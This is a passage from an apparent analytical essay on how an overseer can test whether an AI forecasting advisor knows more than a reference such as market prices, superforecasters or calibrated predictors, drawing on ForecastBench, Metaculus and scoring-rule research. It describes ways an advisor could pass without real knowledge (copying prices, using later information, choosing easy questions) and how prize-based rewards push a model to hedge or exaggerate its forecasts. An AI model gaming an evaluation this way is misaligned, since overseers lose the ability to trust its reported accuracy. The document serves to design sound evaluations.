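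Outcome indistinguishability, which Dwork and colleagues introduced, provides a way to build one. Imagine replacing the real accident record with a simulated one, in which each plant has an accident with the probability that the predictor gave it. A distinguisher is an algorithm that looks at a case and its outcome and returns 0 or 1. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable if every distinguisher A in a chosen class returns 1 almost equally often on real and simulated outcomes:

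|Pr[A(i, real outcome) = 1] − Pr[A(i, simulated outcome) = 1]| ≤ ε

Here i is a randomly chosen case. One distinguisher might return 1 whenever an old plant has an accident. It would return 1 for 0.3 × 2% = 0.6% of plants in the real data, but for only 0.3% under the flat forecast. The difference is 0.003, so this distinguisher distinguishes the flat forecast from the real data if ε is less than 0.003.

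To build a predictor that passes, the overseer repeatedly searches for a distinguisher that can still tell the two records apart, then adjusts the forecasts to remove the difference. In this case, the overseer raises the forecasts for old plants. Each adjustment brings the forecasts closer to the true probabilities by at least some minimum amount, so the process must end.

How good the predictor must be depends on what the distinguishers can see. Dwork and colleagues use the example of a medical board that audits survival forecasts:

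- If the board sees only patients and outcomes, the predictor needs multiaccuracy, which means that its average forecast is right within every group of patients in some collection.
- If the board also sees the forecasts, the predictor needs multicalibration, which means that it is calibrated within every group.
- The board might also be able to ask for forecasts on other patients, or to read the program's code. These audits are stricter, and a predictor that survives them may need far more computation.

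To see the difference between the first two, suppose all old plants have a 2% risk, but a formula gives half of them a 1% risk and the other half 3%. The formula is multiaccurate for old plants because its average for them is right, but it isn't calibrated within that group.

Dwork and colleagues prove that passing the stricter audits takes a lot of computation if either of two assumptions holds. The first is that counting cliques (sets of nodes that are all linked to each other) gets steeply harder as the cliques get larger. The second, which is weaker, is that some problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory have no efficient randomised algorithm.

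Multicalibration is enough for the overseer's purpose. According to *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025), researchers have used it since 2022 to build predictors that compete with a class of rules under many scoring rules at once. *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026) states that if the calibration checks cover the right combinations of rules and scores, the predictor scores worse than the best rule in the class by at most twice the predictor's multicalibration error. An advisor that beats the predictor by more than that bound has therefore beaten every rule in the class.

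That margin is hard to achieve when events are rare. Knowing which half of the plants had nine in ten of the accidents improved the expected Brier score by only 0.000064. Certifying a lead of that size would require a multicalibration error below 0.000032.

In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) use multicalibration to test whether an expert adds information, rather than whether the expert scores better. They divide cases into groups within which no predictor in a given class correlates more than slightly with the outcome. If an expert's forecasts still correlate with outcomes inside a group, the expert is adding information that the class can't provide. This extends the method of swapping forecasts between matched cases, because the cases no longer have to look identical as long as the predictors in the class can't distinguish them.

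In one experiment, the class consisted of eight leading algorithms for reading chest X-rays, and the task was to detect a partly or fully collapsed lung. Overall, three radiologists did about as well as the algorithms. But on the 148 of 500 X-rays where all eight algorithms reported a collapse, the radiologists correctly cleared 43%, 48% and 19% of the patients without one, while still recognising 84%, 73% and 93% of the true cases. A majority vote of five other radiologists determined the correct answers, so some of this apparent knowledge might be a habit that radiologists share in reading X-rays.

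A second experiment used an infinite class of rules. People looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed which groups had succeeded. Alur and colleagues built a reference predictor intended to match every shallow decision tree that used 33 recorded features of the photographs, such as the number of people. It was right 72% of the time, against 67% for the best group of human guessers. The human guesses still helped predict success among photographs for which the reference predictor gave similar forecasts.

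A predictor can satisfy outcome indistinguishability without being correct. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a population in which half the people are certain to have some outcome and half are certain not to, but no efficient algorithm can tell which are which, so none can distinguish a forecast of 50% for everyone from the truth. This is useful to an overseer because an advisor that could tell the two halves apart would easily beat the 50% forecast. The choice of distinguishers determines what counts as ignorance, and therefore what the advisor has to beat.

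### How strong the reference predictor should be

A stronger reference predictor makes a certificate more meaningful, but harder to earn. Suppose every event has either an 80% or a 20% chance of happening, equally often, and the advisor always knows which. The reference predictor sometimes mistakes one kind for the other, but is calibrated, so its forecasts are less extreme when it makes more mistakes. The number of questions that the advisor needs to reach a ratio of 20 to 1, at the expected rate, is:

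| How often the reference predictor identifies the right kind | Its forecasts | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 16 |
| 83% | 70% or 30% | 27 |
| 92% | 75% or 25% | 48 |
| 98% | 79% or 21% | 221 |

The advisor's knowledge is the same in every row. With 100 questions, it would probably pass against the first three reference predictors and fail against the last. Failing against a strong reference predictor is weak evidence that the advisor knows nothing extra, especially when there are few outcomes. Passing against the weakest one shows only that the advisor predicts better than a coin toss.

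*rTaste* (2026) compares the same forecasts with both a weak and a strong reference predictor. AI research agents designed experiments and forecast whether particular results would occur. Their average Brier score was 0.192, better than the 0.240 of a base rate taken from other experiments. The stronger reference predictor was an AI model that read only the original paper and the agents' registered plans. Although the agents had done their own reading and searching, their score was only 0.006 better than the model's (95% confidence interval from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse). An overseer who used only the base rate would have concluded that the agents knew something about their experiments, but the comparison with the AI model does not establish that they knew more than their written plans revealed.

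## Market prices, human forecasters and other references in use

An overseer will often use an existing reference predictor instead of building one. The table lists seven kinds, what an advisor could show by beating each, and how it could beat each without showing that.

| Reference predictor | What a win can show | How an advisor could win anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Constant base rate | The advisor can tell riskier cases from safer ones | Use a more recent average |
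| Statistical model | The advisor has evidence that the model leaves out | Correct a known bias in the model |
| Market price | The advisor knows something that traders had not priced in | Forecast a week after the price was recorded |
| Median of an ordinary crowd | The advisor beats pooled lay opinion | Copy a market price |
| Top human forecasters | The advisor is better than the best people available | Answer easier questions |
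| Weaker trusted model | The advisor improves on an AI system that the overseer already trusts | Read news that the weaker model cannot see |
| The overseer, unaided | The overseer would do better to use the advisor's forecasts | Offer a sensible constant |

### Models, crowds and the overseer's own judgement

Forecasters can have similar scores even when they know very different amounts. In a sports example from Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a statistical model that uses home advantage and the teams' win-loss records beats one that uses only home advantage by 0.8 percentage points, and a prediction market beats the better model by another 0.4. The market's lead is small, but it is half of what a forecaster gains from knowing which teams are playing and how good they are. To interpret an advisor's margin, an overseer needs to know how far apart other forecasters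 are on the same questions.

When the reference is a crowd, the result can depend on how the overseer pools the forecasts. ForecastBench, a continuing contest between AI systems and people, collected forecasts in July 2024 from the general public and from superforecasters, who have outstanding forecasting records. Alur and colleagues compare these forecasts on 498 questions in their report on the AIA Forecaster, an AI system from the investment firm Bridgewater. The public's median forecast has a Brier score of 0.145 and their mean forecast scores 0.159, so an advisor that scored 0.15 would beat the mean but lose to the median. The choice hardly matters for the superforecasters, whose median forecast scores 0.111 and whose mean scores 0.112.

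The AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 on these questions, slightly ahead of the superforecasters, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The lead comes from a statistical correction that pushes forecasts away from 50%, for example from 70% to 81%. Without it, the system scored about 0.1125, slightly behind the superforecasters. The correction can also improve human forecasts, so Alur and colleagues applied it to the superforecasters' answers. The AI system stayed ahead even at the setting that gave the superforecasters their best score.

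A weaker AI model has a practical advantage over people as a reference, because it can answer any number of questions on the same day as the advisor. The AIA Forecaster, which runs on OpenAI's o3 model, scored 0.108 on the 498 questions, while o3 alone scored 0.122. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the system's searching, pooling and correction improve on o3's own forecasts.

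The weaker model needs access to current news, though. On 64 live prediction markets, Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.100 with its search tool and 0.361 without it (lower is better). Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Almost any advisor could beat a reference predictor that had no access to the news.

The overseer's own judgement can be just as easy to beat. Suppose the regulator's chief inspector assigns a 4% risk to 250 of the 1,000 plants and 0% to the rest, but every plant has a 1% risk. The inspector's expected Brier score is then 0.0003 worse than that of a flat 1% forecast. That is almost five times the lead an advisor could gain over the flat forecast if half the plants had 90% of the accidents and the advisor knew which half. The regulator should therefore compare the advisor with a flat forecast as well as with the inspector. The inspector should also record a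 forecast before seeing the advisor's, or the two forecasts will no longer be separate.

### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from sources such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market questions" from four forecasting platforms, including Polymarket and Metaculus.

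In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that the best AI systems had likely reached parity with superforecasters. The top system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and pools the forecasts of several models. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a one-sided p-value of 0.41 for the comparison between this system and the superforecasters, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. The p-values for the leading systems from xAI and Google DeepMind are between 0.14 and 0.16.

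These results do not show a difference, but they do not rule one out either. They would not support a certificate that any of the systems knows more than the superforecasters.

The people and the AI systems also answered different questions. The 39 superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, while the leading systems are forecasting events in 2026. If the later questions were easier, the AI systems would have better Brier scores without being better forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, ForecastBench therefore stopped ranking forecasters by raw Brier scores and began adjusting for each question's difficulty.

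Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, traces how the published code does this. In the main tournament, the difficulty of a market question is the Brier score of the market price on the day when forecasts are due:

adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market price's Brier score

If the price implies a 30% chance and the event happens, the market's Brier score is 0.49. A forecaster who said 40% scores 0.36, so the adjusted score is 0.36 − 0.49 = −0.13. A negative adjusted score means the forecaster did better than the market.

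ForecastBench also has a leaderboard for models that do not see the price. There, a regression estimates one number for each forecaster's skill and one for each question's difficulty, so a question counts as hard if forecasters do worse on it than on their other questions.

The last step converts the average adjusted score into a "Brier Index", on which higher is better:

index = 100 × (1 − √(average adjusted score + C))

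C is the average difficulty of all the market questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026. The superforecasters' adjusted score of −0.0173 gave them an index of 75.6, and the Cassi system's score of −0.0220 gave it 76.6.

The choice of scale also affects forecasts of progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, switching from Brier scores to the index moved the projected date of parity from March to May 2027, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on the other.

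The adjustment uses the market price as a common reference for two groups that never competed directly. The comparison is fair only if the market was about as hard to beat in 2026 as in 2024. If prices had become more accurate, the same lead over the market would take more skill in 2026 than in 2024, and the adjustment would understate the AI systems' progress.

Dominus tests for a related problem, differences in the mix of questions each group received. Forecasters do better relative to the market when the price is close to 50%, so a group that happened to get more of those questions would have an advantage. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix only changes their score from −0.0173 to −0.0179. The correction removes one possible distortion but does not test whether the market itself improved.

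How AI systems compare with superforecasters also depends on the type of question. By July 2026, 17 AI submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard for dataset questions, but Cassi's was the only named system to do so on market questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* argues that dataset questions favour AI systems because they have plentiful data and clear base rates. The overall score is a simple average of the scores on the two types, so it gives the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions the same weight as their 521 dataset questions.

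### What copying the price scores

The market price that tournament entrants see is ten days older than the one ForecastBench uses to measure difficulty. Dominus finds that, over 3,175 questions, the older price has a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767. An entrant that copied the price it was shown would therefore have an adjusted score of about +0.0076, or 70.93 on the index. In August 2026, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better than that.

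ForecastBench runs its own simple models twice on identical questions, once with the price and once without it. Dominus compares 2,916 such pairs from 30 runs. The price improved the index in 29 of the runs, by a median of 15.7 points. Alur and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 76 market questions from ForecastBench, with and without their search tool:

| Forecaster | Without the price | With the price | Price alone |
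|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models (index, higher is better) | 51.5 | 68.1 | 70.9 |
| AIA Forecaster's model, no search (Brier score, lower is better) | 0.116 | 0.103 | 0.096 |
| AIA Forecaster's model with search (Brier score, lower is better) | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.096 |

Without the market price, ForecastBench's own models did little better than answering 50% every time, which scores about 50. With the price, they still did worse than the price itself. The version of the AIA Forecaster with search beat the price without seeing it. That is better evidence of knowledge than any score obtained with the price in the prompt, although 76 questions is a small sample and the test was a backtest, in which search results can leak the answer.

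An overseer who sees only the forecasts may be unable to tell whether an entrant copied market prices because, as Dominus acknowledges, resemblance to the price does not show how an entrant arrived at its forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points to GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model whose forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus finds correlations above 0.99 for 9 of 531 sets of forecasts, and above 0.95 for 77. However, about half of the market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so any competent forecaster will be close to the price on many of them.

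The superforecasters also saw market prices. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Comparing the superforecasters with the Cassi system on market questions may therefore mostly measure how well each adjusts the market price.

Copying the crowd used to help an entrant's score even more on questions that had not yet resolved. ForecastBench (2025) presented rules that scored these questions against the crowd's forecast until the outcome was known. An entrant therefore got a perfect score for matching the crowd and a penalty for departing from it, even if the entrant knew better.

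### Testing 527 entrants at once

Dominus also tested whether each entrant did better or worse than the market by more than chance would explain, resampling the entrant's questions 2,000 times to see how much its average adjusted score varied. Of 527 entrants with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

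This test uses the newer price, from the day forecasts were due. Dominus describes the 442 as having lost to the price they were given, which slightly overstates the result, because an entrant that copied that older price exactly would also tend to lose to the newer one. For the same reason, the test slightly disadvantages the Cassi system and the superforecasters, who might have beaten the older price more convincingly.

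The correction matters because some entrants will be lucky. Dominus sets aside the 437 entrants that were clearly worse than the market before any correction, which leaves 90. If none of those 90 differed from the market, about two would appear to beat it by chance at the usual 2.5% level. Two entrants did appear to beat it, the Cassi system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017).

The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Dominus uses, limits the expected share of false discoveries among the entrants it declares winners. At a 5% limit, a lone winner among 527 would need a p-value below 0.05/527, or about 0.0001. A p-value of 0.004 would be enough only if at least 43 entrants had p-values that low.

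Dominus argues that the uncorrected results are still meaningful for the Cassi system and the superforecasters, because others had singled both out before the reanalysis. This is a good argument for the superforecasters, who were ForecastBench's human reference from the start, but a weaker one for the Cassi system. The Forecasting Research Institute singled that system out because it topped the same leaderboard, largely on the same outcomes, so any luck that put it there would also help it in the reanalysis. A fairer test would use only questions that resolved after the Institute's announcement.

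### A human reference from 2024

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in whether AI systems have caught up. In July 2026, it objected that ForecastBench compares steadily improving AI systems with forecasts people made two years earlier. It said those people worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters usually do better in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives. It also complained that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really dataset questions.

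The Institute had already conceded part of this in its announcement. It said, among other caveats, that it last collected superforecasts in 2024, that the comparison relies on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time, and that the results fit parity better than AI superiority. It promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

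An old reference can still support a narrow claim. The ForecastBench results are evidence that the best AI systems of 2026 forecast about as well as superforecasters who worked mostly alone in July 2024. They are weak evidence about how those systems compare with teams of superforecasters in 2026, who can update their forecasts and use AI tools. An overseer who plans to replace such a team with an AI needs to compare the AI with that team.

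The age of the human forecasts also makes the published scores confusing. In April 2026, the superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions, 80.3 to 75.8. By August they trailed, 75.6 to 76.6, although they had made no new forecasts. Dominus shows that their index fell because C rose by 37% as harder questions resolved.

This drift cannot explain why the order changed, because the same formula applies to everyone on any given date. Reversing the formula gives the best AI system an adjusted score of about +0.002 in April and −0.022 in August, while the superforecasters stayed at −0.0173. So the best AI score improved relative to the market, and this is clearer in the adjusted scores than in the index.

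Good Judgment offers two other comparisons that favour people. One is a *Financial Times* test of forecasts of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. By Good Judgment's account, an AI system only matched the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters beat the market. Before the September 2025 rate cut, for example, they held the probability of a cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. But the Fed makes only about eight rate decisions a year. There was also little room to improve on the market's September forecast, since a 92% forecast of an event that happens has a Brier score of only 0.0064.

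The more recent comparison, Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), reports Brier scores of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the betting market Polymarket on 16 races. It counts the Alaska race, which was still undecided, as a Democratic win. Much of the lead comes from Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the eventual winner a 52% chance and Polymarket gave 43%. If that candidate had lost, the lead would have shrunk from 0.015 to about 0.004. The 16 races are also not independent tests, because a national swing towards one party affects all of them.

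### People who forecast at the same time as the AI systems

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids both old and copied human forecasts in its FutureEval tournaments. Professional forecasters answer the same questions as the AI systems ("bots") during the same season, and Metaculus hides their forecasts from the bots. Wilson reports how a team of leading bots scored against a team of ten professionals, where zero is a tie and a negative score means that the professionals did better:

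| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four seasons but in neither of the last two. Good Judgment's July post cites Metaculus as evidence that professionals win these contests "by a large margin", but this was no longer true in 2026.

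The summer result has an average gap of only 0.26 points and a two-sided p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. The data are therefore compatible with the bots being up to about six points better or worse than the professionals. The improvement since 2025 is much larger than this uncertainty, but the change from spring to summer is not.

The result also depends on which bots represent AI. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer, far worse than the top ten. Choosing the ten that did best against the professionals would reward luck, so Metaculus picks the team by the bots' results on questions the professionals do not answer. An overseer with several candidate advisors could likewise use one set of questions to choose an advisor and another to test it.

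In the summer, professionals took the top four individual places and six of the top ten. But someone who ranks first among hundreds of entrants has probably been lucky as well as skilful, so the team comparison is more reliable.

The bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts, so they cannot have reached parity by copying them, but they may have found betting prices for similar events online. A tie also doesn't show whether the two teams had the same knowledge.

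### Losing to the market and still improving it

Alur and colleagues compared the AIA Forecaster with the market on 1,610 questions, asking for a forecast at five dates in each of 322 heavily traded markets. The market's Brier score was 0.1106 and the AIA Forecaster's was 0.1258. A mixture with a weight of 0.33 on the AIA Forecaster and 0.67 on the market scored 0.106, better than either.

To see how this is possible, let A and M be the Brier scores of the AI system and the market, and let D be the average squared difference between their forecasts. If w is the weight on the AI system, the mixture's score is

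wA + (1 − w)M − w(1 − w)D

The last term is the gain from disagreement. Some positive weight helps whenever D is greater than A − M, which is 0.0152 here. The reported scores imply that D is about 0.043, so the two forecasts typically differed by about 21 percentage points, and some of their errors cancelled out.

An advisor can't exploit this by adding random noise to the price. Noise with an average squared size of D would make the advisor's expected score worse by D, so A − M would equal D and the best weight on the advisor would be zero. An advisor that copies the price exactly has a D of zero and leaves the mixture unchanged.

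Because the weights had to add up to 1, some of the gain may come from toning down overconfident prices. The p-value of 0.057 for the AI system's deficit overstates the evidence, because it was calculated as if the 1,610 questions were independent even though each market's outcome appears five times in the data.

On the 76 market questions from ForecastBench, the same system beat the market price, scoring 0.075 against the price's 0.097. It had the price in its prompt, and mixing in more of the price made its forecasts slightly worse. In the live test on 64 markets, it did not have the price and scored 0.100 against the market's 0.111. With so few markets, that difference could easily be chance.

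A win over the market therefore means more if the market is heavily traded. How much it means also depends on the subject. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. The overseer should correct prices in those areas for the bias before using them as a reference.

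### Settling the terms in advance

The regulator of the 1,000 plants could use insurance premiums as a market reference, after removing the insurers' costs and profits and checking the implied risks against past accidents. Before the year begins, it would need to settle four points:

1. Who sees the premiums. The regulator can run the advisor once with them and once without. The run without them is a better guide to what the advisor would know about plants that have no insurance. The run with them shows whether the advisor can improve on the premiums.
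2. When each forecast becomes final. If insurers set premiums in October and the advisor forecasts in January, the advisor can win by reading three months of inspection reports that the insurers never had.
3. Which plants count. The regulator should include all 1,000 or choose some at random. If the advisor can skip plants, it can avoid those where the insurers are likely to know more.
4. How many advisors enter. Suppose 20 companies submit one each, none of them knows anything, and each has a 5% chance of passing. If their results are independent, at least one will pass 64% of the time.

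If the corrected premiums give the true risks, the regulator can keep the overall chance of a false certificate below 5% by requiring a likelihood ratio of 400 to 1 instead of 20 to 1. The higher threshold would also delay good advisors. The advisor that can identify the dangerous half of the plants reaches 41 to 1 against the flat 1% forecast in a typical year, so it would pass the lower threshold after one year but need two years to pass the higher one. It would take longer still against accurate premiums.

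A company can try any number of versions of its advisor on past accidents without affecting these figures, as long as it submits only one before the test year begins. If it submits 30 and later reports only the best, the regulator has to count all 30.

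## How rewards for beating the reference distort forecasts

The previous sections mostly treated the advisor's forecasts as fixed. But passing the test may win a company a contract or earn a model in training a higher reward, so the forecasts can depend on what is rewarded. A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts, but an advisor rewarded only for passing may be more likely to pass if it reports something other than its honest forecast.

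Suppose the reference predictor gives an event a 50% chance and the advisor believes the chance is 60%. The advisor wins a prize if its Brier score is better than the reference predictor's.

| Advisor's report | Chance of winning the prize | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 60% | 0.248 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 80% | 60% | 0.280 |
| 100% | 60% | 0.400 |

Every report above 50% wins if the event happens and loses if it doesn't. The prize therefore gives the advisor a reason to choose the correct side of 50%, but no reason to report 60% instead of 100%.

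### More questions do not restore honesty

Now suppose there are 100 independent questions like this one. If the advisor reports 60% each time, it beats the reference predictor when at least 56 of the events happen, which has a probability of 82%. If it reports 51% each time, it needs only 51 events and wins 97% of the time. The advisor is now more likely to win the prize with forecasts that barely differ from the reference predictor's.

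*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) calls this hedging and studies a contest in which one forecaster knows the true chances and the others always say 50%. If the true chances are 90% and there are at least 32 questions, the informed forecaster is more likely to win by reporting 70% than by reporting anything close to 90%. In this contest, the incentive to hedge remains however many questions are added, although contest organisers often assume that honesty becomes the best strategy as the number grows.

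A high pass mark has the opposite effect. Suppose the overseer requires a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 after ten questions. The honest advisor can't pass, because even if all ten events happen its ratio is only 1.2¹⁰, or about 6. At the expected rate, it would need about 150 questions. An advisor that exaggerates and reports 80% each time passes if at least nine events happen, which has a probability of 4.6%. The exaggeration makes the forecasts worse, but it doesn't weaken the 5% limit on false certificates.

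Competing against a rival can also reward exaggeration. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and its rival reports 90%. If the forecaster honestly reports 80%, it wins only if the event doesn't happen, so it expects a 20% chance of winning. It can raise that to 80% by reporting more than 90%.

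This happens in practice. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions, to predict American college basketball games. He told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and the other entrants' likely submissions, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five.

Monroe and colleagues find that two contestants will be approximately honest if both have a real chance of winning and neither can predict the other's forecasts well. But an advisor can often predict the reference predictor's forecasts.

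### Paying for the lead

The simplest fix is to replace the prize with a payment equal to the reference predictor's Brier score minus the advisor's. As long as the advisor cannot affect the reference predictor's score, reporting honestly maximizes the advisor's expected payment.

If there has to be a single prize, the organiser needs a lottery. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic contest can always make honesty strictly better than every other report. In their mechanism, ELF, each of n forecasters wins with probability

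1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

where a forecaster's score is 1 minus its Brier score. If the advisor reports its true belief of 60% against the reference predictor's 50%, it wins with probability 54.5% if the event happens and 44.5% if it doesn't, which averages 50.5%. Reporting 100% would lower the average to 42.5%.

When there are several questions, Witkowski and colleagues run a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Honesty is still the best strategy if the forecasters regard the questions as independent, and with enough independent questions the most accurate forecaster almost certainly wins the prize.

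ELF can require a very large number of questions because its lotteries add a lot of noise. An advisor that wins each lottery with probability 50.5% needs about 27,000 questions to have a 95% chance of winning the prize. If forecasters reported honestly anyway, adding up Brier scores would take about 260. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *WOMAC* that they know of no meaningful competition that has used ELF, and that they think its randomness is an important reason.

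Srinivasan and colleagues' deterministic alternative scores each forecaster against a combination of the other entrants' forecasts, weighted by how well they matched past outcomes. This reduces the role of luck, but they do not prove that it makes honesty the best strategy. It also suits an overseer badly. An advisor that used knowledge nobody else had would lose points because its forecasts would differ from everyone else's.

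Subtracting another forecaster's score from an advisor's does not distort the advisor's forecast, but dividing by it can. Suppose the organiser set each forecaster's chance of winning to its score divided by the sum of all the scores. If the reference predictor forecast 50%, an advisor whose own estimate was 60% would then do best by reporting about 56%. Developers can make the same mistake when training AI systems.

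### Contracts that only informed forecasters accept

*Contracts and uncertainty* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2007) shows that an overseer cannot replace testing with a contract that only informed forecasters would want, if the contract depends only on one forecaster's report and the outcomes, and any probability is allowed. The uninformed forecaster in the paper is so cautious that it accepts a contract only if its expected payoff is acceptable whatever the true probabilities are.

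For example, suppose a forecaster must say whether an event is more than 50% likely. Its contract pays 11 if it says "yes" and the event happens, or "no" and the event doesn't, and it loses 10 otherwise. An informed forecaster expects to gain at least 0.5. An uninformed forecaster that always says "yes" is sure to lose 10 if the event can't happen. But if it chooses by tossing a fair coin, it has an even chance of being right whatever the truth, so its expected gain is 0.5. For any other such contract, the minimax argument that defeats single-forecaster tests also gives a suitable lottery.

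*Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued* (Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues, 2011) avoids this result by restricting the probabilities an informed forecaster might hold. Suppose everyone knows that the chance of rain is equally likely to be 80% or 20%, but only an informed forecaster knows which. A contract pays 1 for correctly predicting whether it will rain and charges 2 for a wrong prediction. An informed forecaster expects to gain 0.4. An uninformed forecaster, for whom the chance of rain averages out to 50%, expects to lose 0.5 and refuses the contract.

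The contract would fail if the true chance could also be exactly 50%, because it would then have to attract a forecaster who knew the chance was 50%, and that forecaster would expect the same payoff as an ignorant one. But a tester who already thinks the chance is 50% on average would learn little from such a forecaster, which is why the paper calls only some experts "valuable".

Barreras and Riascos get around the impossibility by making the payment depend on a rival's forecast. Their contract, which pays the difference in Brier penalties plus a small bonus, can also separate two forecasters who both know something. Suppose one knows the true probability to within 5 percentage points and the other to within 20. If each judges the contract by its worst case, in which the rival is exactly right, the better forecaster fears an expected loss of 0.05², or 0.0025, before the bonus, and the other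 fears a loss of 0.04. A bonus of 0.01 will therefore attract only the better forecaster. The forecasters reveal what they know by accepting or refusing the contract, before the outcome is known.

In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026) redefine an expert as someone who may start with the same beliefs as a charlatan but can learn more after accepting the contract. Under the contract, the forecaster receives a fixed sum, names the outcome it considers least likely, and pays a penalty if that outcome occurs.

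In their example, one of two outcomes has a 75% chance, but nobody knows which. A pilot study identifies the right one 75% of the time. Someone who considers the two outcomes equally likely has a 50% chance of paying the penalty without the study and a 37.5% chance with it. Suppose the study costs 5, the payment is 45 and the penalty is 100. The expert, who runs the study, expects to gain 45 − 37.5 − 5 = 2.5, while the charlatan, who doesn't, expects to lose 50 − 45 = 5.

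A charlatan with stronger opinions would still accept this contract. If it believed one outcome had a 60% chance, it would name the other and expect to gain 5. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract can attract every expert and deter every charlatan, because a charlatan may already hold the belief an expert would reach by studying. So a forecaster that refuses this contract is a charlatan, but one that accepts it isn't necessarily an expert. The tester also has to know roughly how much an expert can learn and at what cost.

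The results make different assumptions about how an uninformed forecaster weighs risk:

| Result | How the uninformed forecaster decides | Can a contract screen it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Olszewski and Sandroni | By its worst case over all probabilities | No |
| Babaioff and colleagues | By its average payoff under a shared prior | Yes, if the average is not itself a permitted probability |
| Barreras and Riascos | By its worst case, including a perfectly informed rival | Yes, if it can't predict the rival |
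| Whitmeyer and Zhang | By its average payoff under its own beliefs | Only for some beliefs |

### When the payment is a training reward

A developer can let a model in training decline a question for a reward of zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes something similar for tests of factual knowledge, with instructions that state how confident a model should be before it answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and "I don't know" earns nothing, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident.

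Training favours whatever earns the most reward on average, so there is no particular reason to expect a trained model to act on its worst case. Barreras and Riascos's contract would probably not deter it unless it had often faced well-informed rivals in training. It fits better to assume that forecasters maximise their average payoff, with the mix of training questions as the prior. But a model may then accept an unfamiliar kind of question because it was never trained to decline.

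Whitmeyer and Zhang's idea of an expert fits an AI system that can search for information. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search for news and make forecasts, then gave the articles it found to other models. The Brier score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, summed over all possible answers, was 0.612 with the articles and 0.725 without them.

The form of the reward also affects forecasts. A model that earned 1 for beating a 50% reference and 0 otherwise would have the incentives shown in the first table of this section. Developers often reward models only for correct answers. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that this does not penalise overconfidence, and reports that adding a Brier score to the reward improves both accuracy and calibration.

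Training on even a proper score can distort forecasts. A common method called GRPO has the model answer each question several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the average is harmless, and it makes rewarding the model for its lead over a reference predictor the same as rewarding its own score, because the reference's score is the same for every answer in the group and cancels out.

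The division is the problem. For large groups, Ye and colleagues show that it shifts the report that training favours, from the correct probability q of each outcome to probabilities in proportion to

q ÷ (spread of the model's rewards when that outcome occurs)

Suppose the correct forecast is 80% and the model's answers cluster around it. Small differences between the answers change the Brier score four times as much if the event doesn't happen as if it does. Training therefore gives the event happening a weight of 0.8/1 and the event not happening a weight of 0.2/4, which makes the target forecast 94%. Once the answers reach 94%, the target rises above 98%.

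Experiments confirm the effect. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found that GRPO made models highly overconfident about chance events, while two other training methods with the same reward produced well-calibrated models. When Ye and colleagues removed the division, their model's Brier and log scores improved, but its top answer was right about as often as before, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

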